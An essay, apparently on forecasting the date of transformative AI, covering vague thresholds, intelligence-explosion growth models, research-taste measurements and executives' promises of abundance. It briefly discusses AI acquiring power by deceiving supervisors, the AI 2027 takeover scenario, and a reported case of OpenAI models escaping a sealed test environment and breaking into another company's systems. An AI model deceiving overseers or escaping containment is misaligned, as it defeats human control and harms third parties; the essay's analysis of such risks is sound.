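An epistemicist who thought each sharpening equally likely to be correct could average the three figures and answer 55%. A supervaluationist would give a 15% chance that transformative AI will definitely have arrived, a 10% chance that it definitely won't have, and a 75% chance that the question will have no true answer. Both have the same expectations about AI. If the forecaster publishes only "55%", readers can't tell that most of the uncertainty is about what "transformative AI" means.

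Epistemicists give each day in the borderline period a tiny probability of being the day of the transition, and they point out that someone who bet against every one of those days would be certain to lose a bet. Some philosophers reject this reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Schiffer denies that ordinary probability applies to vague matters, and Hartry Field thinks that no rational person could be afraid of having only just become old. Worrying that AI became transformative last Tuesday would be similarly strange. Forecasters can avoid this dispute by attaching their probabilities to exact definitions of transformative AI, as with the 90%, 60% and 15% above.

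### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) raise a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote after some commentators had called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI. They grant that nobody agrees on a definition of AGI but think this is beside the point, because a momentous achievement ought to be obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded and its use had large effects straight away. They argue that AGI would not be a milestone of this kind, because people could not observe its arrival and large effects would not follow at once.

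They expect the economic effects to be slow because these depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions. Companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. Even in the industrial revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and it was remarkable mainly because it lasted so long.

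They also deny that reaching AGI would suddenly make AI dangerous. They argue that such worries confuse capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, with power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system by choosing what it may do without supervision. So however capable AI becomes, there need not be a critical point after which people cannot stay in control.

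This leaves the question of whether anyone could tell that AGI had arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions into three types and find a flaw in each:

| What the definition is based on | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Effects on the world | These depend on how people use AI, so nobody can test for them in a laboratory |
| Internal workings, such as real understanding | These are hard to observe, and AI may transform the world without humanlike ones |
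| Behaviour in tests | Companies can build systems that pass the tests without being useful |

They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should not change what businesses or governments do, and that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about observation is convincing for effect thresholds, but it shows only that nobody could announce the crossing of such a threshold at the time, not that the crossing has no date. If people in 2060 can look back and agree that AI transformed the world in the 2040s, the transformation had a date, to within a decade.

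The argument about control is weaker. People can choose to keep a capable system under supervision, but that doesn't mean they will, and in *AI 2027* the fatal choice is made by a 6–4 vote. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that businesses have strong reasons to supervise their systems and that regulation can add to these. The harder question is whether a sufficiently capable system could acquire power that nobody meant to give it, for example by deceiving its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have answered this elsewhere, but the claim that there is no critical point depends heavily on that answer.

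They also concede that AI might become able to improve itself without the usual bottlenecks, which could cause sudden effects even if wider diffusion remained slow, so they want early warning systems for this ability. That threshold is worth watching for, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. They argue that AGI could arrive well before self-improvement or well after it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is far more optimistic about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor but also thinks the year matters little. In remarks quoted by AI Magazine (2025), he said that whether AGI is declared in 2026 or 2028 is "way less important" than the smooth exponential progress he expected to continue.

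### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to set good goals, and three of these traps are directly relevant to dates.

One problem is the illusion of consensus, where people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Another is bad science. If a concept is underspecified, no result can clearly count against a claim about it, and a forecast of AGI by 2030 is hard to refute if its author can decide in 2030 what AGI means. A third is "generality debt", or putting off decisions about what a system is for by saying that it will be general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle,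 and whether it can cope with problems unlike those in its training. A system could improve greatly on one of these without improving on another.

They recommend several specific goals in place of one vague one. This is good advice for forecasters too, since they can date an Automated Coder and a doubling of economic growth separately. But a poor goal can still be a reasonable subject for a forecast. For example, a demographer could usefully predict that a town will become a big city by 2060, even though the town would be unwise to make that its only aim.

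Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think contested concepts are bad in themselves. Privacy and fairness are contested, and arguments about them bring out differences in values, as do arguments about AGI. Someone who cares about wages and someone who cares about scientific discovery have good reasons to set the threshold for AGI in different places, and technical work on the definition wouldn't remove those reasons.

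### Hikers in a cloud

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord defended vague thresholds by comparing them to a cloud that hikers pass through as they climb a mountain. Before setting out, the hikers discuss what it will be like inside the cloud and then above it. After hours of climbing they notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens until they can see only eight metres, then starts to thin. At many points they could argue about whether they are in the cloud yet, but they are clearly inside it at some stage and above it later. The idea of the cloud also helps them prepare, since they have brought ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view.

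Ord compares AGI to a cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above it. In his view, both ideas are useful when the milestones are far off and much less useful when they are near, and he thinks AI development has already entered the haze around AGI.

This is why the same vagueness can be harmless in a long-range forecast and ruinous in a short-range one. In the invented case, the borderline period lasted eight years, from 2026 to 2034. Those eight years would hardly matter to someone who predicted in 1990 that transformative AI would arrive "around 2030", forty years later. But they would be twice as long as the whole forecast of someone who said in 2025 that it would arrive "in about four years".

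But a cloud is simpler than AI. Hikers climb through it along one dimension, height, and can agree about how far they can see. The comparison would be closer if some hikers were in thick fog while others at the same height stood in sunshine. It also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anything important changes at the point where the haze becomes thick enough to be called a cloud.

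Ord's own threshold is meant to address that doubt. He wants to date when AI brings civilisational change, and he gives three examples: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. One reader objected that these are as vague as AGI and could happen at very different times. People might argue for years about whether AI "could" take over, and it is unclear how to distinguish the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed.

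Ord accepted both points but didn't think an exact definition would serve him better. He wants to know the deadline for solving alignment or pausing AI development. A forecaster could instead date an exact event, such as AI becoming able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, but would then need a second forecast of how that event relates to the deadline. The exact date might also depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with people only because the law requires a responsible human, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

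I think Ord is right that precision can make a threshold less relevant.

 The objection still has force when forecasters compare dates, because two people who both accept Ord's threshold could have different examples in mind.

### Defining the threshold by what depends on it

Kokotajlo had taken the same approach some years before *AI 2027*. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020), he argued that people planning their careers should care about the *point of no return*, which he defined as the day when people working on AI safety "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day could come years before AI visibly controls anything.

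He gave three examples. A superhuman AI might still be confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. Weaker AIs might have become so profitable that slowing down was politically impossible. Or AI persuasion tools might have made public debate so tribal that nobody could get governments to take the risk seriously.

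This definition removes some of the ambiguity by specifying whose decisions the date is meant to inform, and it avoids the need to argue about true intelligence or generality. But "significantly" is as vague as "substantial", and different people lose their influence at different times. A minister might still have time to act when a student starting a doctorate would finish too late. Kokotajlo acknowledged that influence might fade over several years, and that the loss might already have begun.

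The vagueness now lies in the point of no return, but planners can often work around it. Suppose a research group is considering a five-year project and expects to have 60% as much influence over the outcome when it finishes as it has now. The project is worth choosing over one that produces results immediately if, at today's level of influence, its results would be more than about 1.7 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.6). The group has to estimate how quickly its influence will decline, but it doesn't have to decide which day is the point of no return.

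Other decisions do need a line, because a law or contract has to take effect at a definite point. Its drafters can choose that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. But someone who openly adopts that cut-off for a special purpose doesn't have to defend it as the true boundary of childhood. A government could likewise require extra safeguards once AI does 20% of some kind of work, without claiming that 19% is insubstantial. People could then criticise the line for being too early, too late or too easy to evade, which is more useful than objecting that it doesn't mark real AGI.

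A threshold defined by its use in decisions may be even harder to recognise than AGI. In Kokotajlo's laboratory example, the point of no return passes while the AI is still confined and daily life looks normal. To know that it had passed, people would have to know what they could still have achieved by trying, and they might still disagree about that long afterwards. Anyone who wants to act before such a point needs an earlier, more visible sign, though the sign they choose might come too late. Sarma and colleagues propose one such sign, AI doing more than half of AI research.

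## Whether the transition happens all at once

A single date describes a change well only if the change is short. Unlike the start of a war, the industrial revolution isn't dated to a particular day, or even a year. In *AI 2027*, the steps from superhuman coder to superintelligence fit into one year, but if they took thirty, knowing the date of the first would be little help in predicting the last.

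A single date would be enough to describe the transition only if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time and the rest of the world changed soon afterwards. The speed of AI progress depends largely on whether AI can speed up AI research, and the speed of the wider change depends on what firms, governments and everyone else do with it.

### The feedback argument

The case for a short transition starts from Good's intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into an explicit argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Setting aside disasters and deliberate efforts to prevent it, the argument is:

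1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers supports the third premise with a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose intelligence has a numerical scale, and a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build one 10% more intelligent than itself. If every generation does the same, intelligence increases more than tenfold in 25 generations. Chalmers thought an opponent's best option was probably to deny the proportionality thesis.

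He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades. His argument could therefore be sound even if the transition took most of a lifetime. To conclude from it that the transition would be short, one also has to know how long each generation of AI takes.

### A simple growth model

Suppose AI's first doubling in capability takes a year and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. The table shows how long it takes to reach various levels when doublings get 20% shorter each time (*r* = 0.8) and when they get 25% longer (*r* = 1.25), with steady exponential growth for comparison.

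| Capability, compared with the start | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 times | 1.8 years | 2 years | 2.3 years |
| 32 times | 3.4 years | 5 years | 8.2 years |
| 1,024 times | 4.5 years | 10 years | 33.3 years |

With *r* = 0.8, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must stop applying before then. With *r* = 1.25, progress never stops, but it takes a generation to get as far as the *r* = 0.8 case does in four and a half years.

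The two runs are less than six months apart after two doublings and almost 29 years apart after ten. A couple of years of data might therefore look much the same whether AI progress was about to accelerate sharply or slow down, especially since there is no agreed way to measure a doubling of capability.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what *r* depends on when computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient, and so need correspondingly less computation to reach the same capability. Each doubling of efficiency is quicker than the last if this makes further improvements arrive more than 1% faster, and slower if it speeds them up by less than 1%. Economists call this percentage response an elasticity. When it is a constant ε, *r* = 2^(1−ε), so the accelerating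 run in the table corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.32 and the slowing run to about 0.68.

The elasticity is the sum of two effects. The first is how past discoveries affect the difficulty of making new ones, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors this effect alone is well below 1. The second is that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. If past discoveries contribute 0.4, the help from AI has to contribute more than 0.6 for progress to accelerate without outside inputs. In this model, an intelligence explosion follows only if the two effects add up to more than 1, whereas Good had written that it would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

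Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close AI progress was to self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speed-ups AI engineers reported, the actual gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents came out, although it seemed to be rising.

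### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues, among other objections, that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have offered too little evidence for it. That was a fair complaint about Good and Chalmers, who had almost nothing to measure. It is less fair now that people can measure how much AI helps with AI research, though the measurements don't all point to an intelligence explosion.

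Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up if the amount of work people and machines can do in a given time grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose the next doubling of capability needs twice as much research as the last one, but the last one made AI researchers three times as productive. The next doubling will then take two-thirds as long. Better chips did not add to the supply of chip researchers in a similar way.

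Bottlenecks are a more serious problem, because a process can't go faster than its slowest essential step. If AI did nine-tenths of research instantly and the other tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster, though that would still be a huge change. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks: human labour, data, and computing power for training, experiments and running the AI researchers.

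AI progress may depend heavily on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times more efficient. An AI that was brilliant at inventing architectures might therefore speed up progress less than expected, unless it was also good at finding, filtering or producing data.

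Some methods help only when a company trains a very large model, and this may be another bottleneck. If computing power stayed fixed, AI researchers would never train models large enough to benefit from these methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, accepts that this counts against an explosion. He thinks the effect is small, but his estimate depends on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

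Thorstad adds that physics limits how far hardware can improve. This is true, but AI could still become far more capable than people before reaching that limit.

Finally, he argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement at tasks such as chess and Go. Whether the improvement looks linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, on which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, and it is not obvious which is the better measure of intelligence.

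Thorstad is right that an explosion doesn't follow automatically from human-level AI. But none of his objections shows that *r* is above 1. Its value depends on numbers that people have only recently begun to estimate.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project has a model that turns such estimates into dates. One of its inputs is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI let these engineers work twice as fast as they would without it, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20 times normal speed. In the simplest version of the calculation, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

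Once AI has automated coding, the pace of progress in the model depends heavily on *research taste*, the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. AI with better taste learns more from the same computing power, so its successor arrives sooner and has even better taste. If this effect is strong enough, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Superintelligence then arrives soon after the Automated Coder, but it could take years if the effect is weak.

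Earlier versions of the model assumed that AI systems benefited from each discovery as soon as they made it. The team changed this in August 2026 because a new training method can't help with research until a company has used it to train an AI system. The revised model simulates those training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

The growth model above shows why the delay matters most in the fastest scenarios. With *r* = 0.8, every doubling after the seventh takes less than three months. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous gw (2026) writes that outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first seven would take as long as before, but the eleventh to twentieth would take 30 months in total instead of about six. Three months is only an illustration,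 because a company might shorten the delay by training smaller models or updating old ones.

The forecasters adjust the model's output in different directions. Brendan Halstead, one of its developers, thinks the model may omit some unavoidable steps, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum of six months between Automated Coder and TED-AI. Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. All of them now forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, so a government that slowed it down would not prove them wrong.

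### Measuring research taste

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how quickly AI's research taste was improving. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it directly. They wrote eight AI research tasks and had each model act as a researcher who designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate AI always did the programming. Each attempt could use one high-end processor for up to 40 hours. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

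Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computation, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. This measure of efficiency had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Each Opus run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's other settings, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that AI will improve as fast at choosing problems, which they didn't test, as at designing experiments.

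Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign of acceleration in the models' final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their final results is improving at the same pace as before. An intelligence explosion needs both speed and quality, since AIs doing research would soon have to go beyond anything people had found. The tasks were also unusually tidy. The scoring method is often hidden in real research, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or more, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

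They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a major component that didn't already exist in the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either. Most people in AI research aren't inventing new methods most of the time, and nobody knows how much of the field's progress depends on the times when they do.

In a more direct test of invention, models would have to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. In *TasteVal*, the models improved mainly by getting better at tuning and adapting known ideas, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

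### Whether AI research is already speeding up

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, parts of which the company redacted. Progress there had roughly doubled in speed, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that growth in training compute had not sped up. This counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, which holds that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson finds it more plausible that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and the evidence doesn't rule that out. He became more confident in an intelligence explosion but thought it "could still go either way."

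The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress had also doubled in speed, but this happened in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to cause it. The likely cause was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems and which produced the first "reasoning" models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, about when these models appeared. Anthropic might have had the same speed-up a year or so later. In the growth model, such a change shortens one doubling and leaves *r* at 1 afterwards, so it brings the transition forward without making it explosive.

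A second set of data concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Loss* measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these data for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

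The comparison is striking partly because the earlier period was so slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. According to gw, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once, which would produce a sharp bend in the graph even if AI had contributed nothing. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement, but he doubts this and thinks the data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating.

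Loss also differs from what a finished model can do because it leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point by comparing GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026 the gap runs the other way, since capability indices do not show the bend seen in loss. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone explains the gap, it would be a mistake to treat a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in the speed of AI progress.

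### The diffusion argument

Even if AI became superhuman within months, the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect could delay its economic effects by decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes four stages, each with its own speed limit: progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, their adoption by individuals and firms, and the slower reorganisation of work around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity at first, because owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and production lines around small motors and retrained their workers.

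"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because people need evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it. The paper also warns against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In one 2024 survey it cites, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

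Revenue suggests that use has grown quickly since then. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times during 2026. This counts against the expectation that businesses would hesitate for years before paying for AI. It counts less against Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, because a firm can spend a great deal on AI while its employees do roughly the same jobs in the same departments, just as factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors without at first reorganizing their factories.

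The diffusion argument is much weaker inside an AI company. Its researchers adopt new tools quickly, their work is mostly digital, and the company needs no regulator's approval to use its own model for its own experiments. The feedback loop could therefore run for many cycles before hospitals or courts had changed much. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate even if broad ones did not.

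One transition can have two dates. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2029 and most of the economy takes another 40 years to reorganise around it, about as long as factories took with electricity. Two people could agree about every event in between and still date the transition differently, one to 2029 because they mean the capability and the other to 2069 because they mean its effect.

Forty years is probably too long for a technology that can do some of the reorganising itself. A superintelligent AI could presumably redesign a factory and train its workers, which electric motors could not do, and new firms could start with AI in charge of most tasks instead of converting old ones. But a clinical trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years, and building power stations, holding elections and deciding court cases would also still take time. So the second date might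 come five years after the first in software and thirty years after it in medicine or construction.

Some large effects could occur before AI spreads through the economy. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI needs only a few officials to trust it with factories and weapons, and most of the economy never has time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people can refuse to give a system that much power. If people do refuse, they have decades to adjust between the arrival of the capability and its large effects, but otherwise the worst effects could follow within a year or two.

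## How dates are used in promises of abundance

If AI's large effects can come decades after the capability that causes them, a promise of abundance needs evidence for two dates. The usual argument runs:

1. AI will reach level X in year Y.
2. Once AI reaches level X, disease, scarcity or drudgery will end within Z years.
3. Therefore disease, scarcity or drudgery will end by year Y + Z.

The argument is valid, but benchmarks and theorems bear mainly on the first premise, and the second is about hospitals, power stations and governments. The uncertainties in the two premises also add up. A forecaster who expects AI to reach level X between 2027 and 2035, and the benefits to follow 5 to 30 years later, can only place the benefits between 2032 and 2065.

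### What a near date adds

A promise that AI will cure cancer by a near date gives people much more reason to act this year than a promise that it will do so eventually. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so bringing a cure forward by even one year would matter enormously. Singh (2026) reports in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that on 19 November 2026, shortly before shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about his father and a treatment that had come too late.

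Investors care about the date because they discount distant profits. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a profit expected in 2045 is worth about a quarter as much today as the same profit expected in 2030 (1 ÷ 1.1¹⁵ ≈ 0.24).

A near date can also make present harms look acceptable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because he thought people weren't set up to solve climate change together and AGI had the best chance of solving it. If AGI solved the problem in 2030, the extra emissions might be justified, but by 2070 they would have done decades of damage. Even if AGI arrived early, it wouldn't necessarily be able to get governments to cooperate.

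### Kurzweil: 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's 2029 is a threshold claim that an AI will pass a valid Turing test. He defines 2045, when he thinks people will merge with machines, mostly by a quantity of intelligence too, the billionfold increase that puzzled AI Impacts. That definition leaves out who would have the intelligence, what they would use it for, and whether they would be healthier or richer, so 2045 is closer to a second value of Y than to a benefit date that would make Z 16 years.

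Neither year has arrived yet. Progress in AI has made the 2029 forecast seem far less eccentric than it did in 2005, but has done little to support the predicted merger with machines. That merger also depends on brain research, medical regulators, and how many people would want it.

### Amodei's five to ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei separates the two claims much more clearly. He starts a "5-10 year clock" when what he calls *powerful AI* arrives. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory experiments. It runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, then set the question aside. Nearly all of the essay is about the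 5 to 10 years after it arrives.

He derives his figure for medicine, which is unusual in this kind of writing. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as often, the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years.

He justifies the factor of ten by arguing that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many of them could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could be used to edit genes. He doubts that AI could compress a century into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

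Amodei's arithmetic for cancer is less convincing. He notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and concludes that people were on track to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that rate, deaths would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. The 95% reduction he thinks possible would take nearly 150 years. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would therefore leave cancer death rates at 13% of today's level, unless AI also improved on the trend.

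He is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so catching up would take slightly more than ten years, and longer if the population grew. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy. He gives no date for the end of drudgery, and expects people to keep doing useful paid work for a while after powerful AI arrives.

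### From an essay to a share offering

In early 2025, Amodei said powerful AI could come in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly come by 2030. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he gave a "decent chance" that it would come within one to two years and a very strong chance that it would come within the next few. His earliest date was now only about a year later than before.

The benefit claim changed more. In August 2026 Amodei conceded on X that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and called the line about curing cancer a cliché that most people think is deceptive (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). By late September he was again predicting that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next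 decade*). In a November video for potential buyers of Anthropic's shares, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

The 2024 forecast counted years from the arrival of powerful AI, whereas in the video the countdown had already begun. The two forecasts are compatible only if powerful AI arrives very soon or the medical advances take less than the full ten years. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2028, for example, the original window would run from 2033 to 2038, while the new deadline falls in 2036.

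In the video, Amodei also dropped several qualifications he had made in the essay. There he expected some rare cancers to persist, thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse, and predicted better treatment for heart disease, not its disappearance. The video kept one condition, that people "do this right". In their letter to investors, he and his co-founders wrote more cautiously of "potentially" curing these diseases.

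Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year promise impossible. Other experts expected AI to help but thought long clinical trials ruled out complete cures by then, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, objects that cancer is more than one disease and calls a cure for mental illness on that schedule "absolute fantasy". Amodei had acknowledged in 2024 that cancer is extremely varied, so the disagreement is about how many of its forms AI could work on at once and how long each would take.

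By December 2026 AI could prove unsolved theorems, which is one part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. It had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October and seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, as Todd (2026) describes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. But TechSpot pointed out in November that AI had not yet cured any disease.

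The nearest thing to evidence for the medical claim is a molecular machine that Anthropic's Claude found in September, which may be a new mechanism for gene editing. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered it essentially the same as unpublished work there. Amodei's factor of ten depends on discoveries of roughly this kind. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen stretches of DNA, but regulators didn't approve a treatment based on it until late 2023. At that pace, a discovery made in 2026 would reach patients in 2037.

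### Altman's abundant 2030s

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, Altman predicted that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those two things "(and good governance)" people could theoretically have anything else. He did not say how long the benefits would take to follow the capabilities. He mentioned governance only in parentheses, although almost everything that could keep the capabilities from producing the benefits depends on it.

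In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called these predictions bold, with reservations about the word "may" and what the terms meant. The 2026 prediction came true, most clearly in mathematics. The 2027 prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong, because Altman wrote only that the robots "may" arrive.

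OpenAI has also set dates for its research goals. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and he warned that it might fail. Whether the company met the first goal depends on what counts as an intern's work, but the *TasteVal* results suggest that models can now do a fair amount of that work. Both goals are capability thresholds, so even if OpenAI meets the second on time, people outside the company will still have to wait for the benefits.

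In July 2026 Altman went further and said "We are now, like, in the singularity", adding that it would be "hugely positive". Riemer and Peter (2026) disagree in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They note that days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An expert cited in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought the break-in didn't prove Altman's claim.

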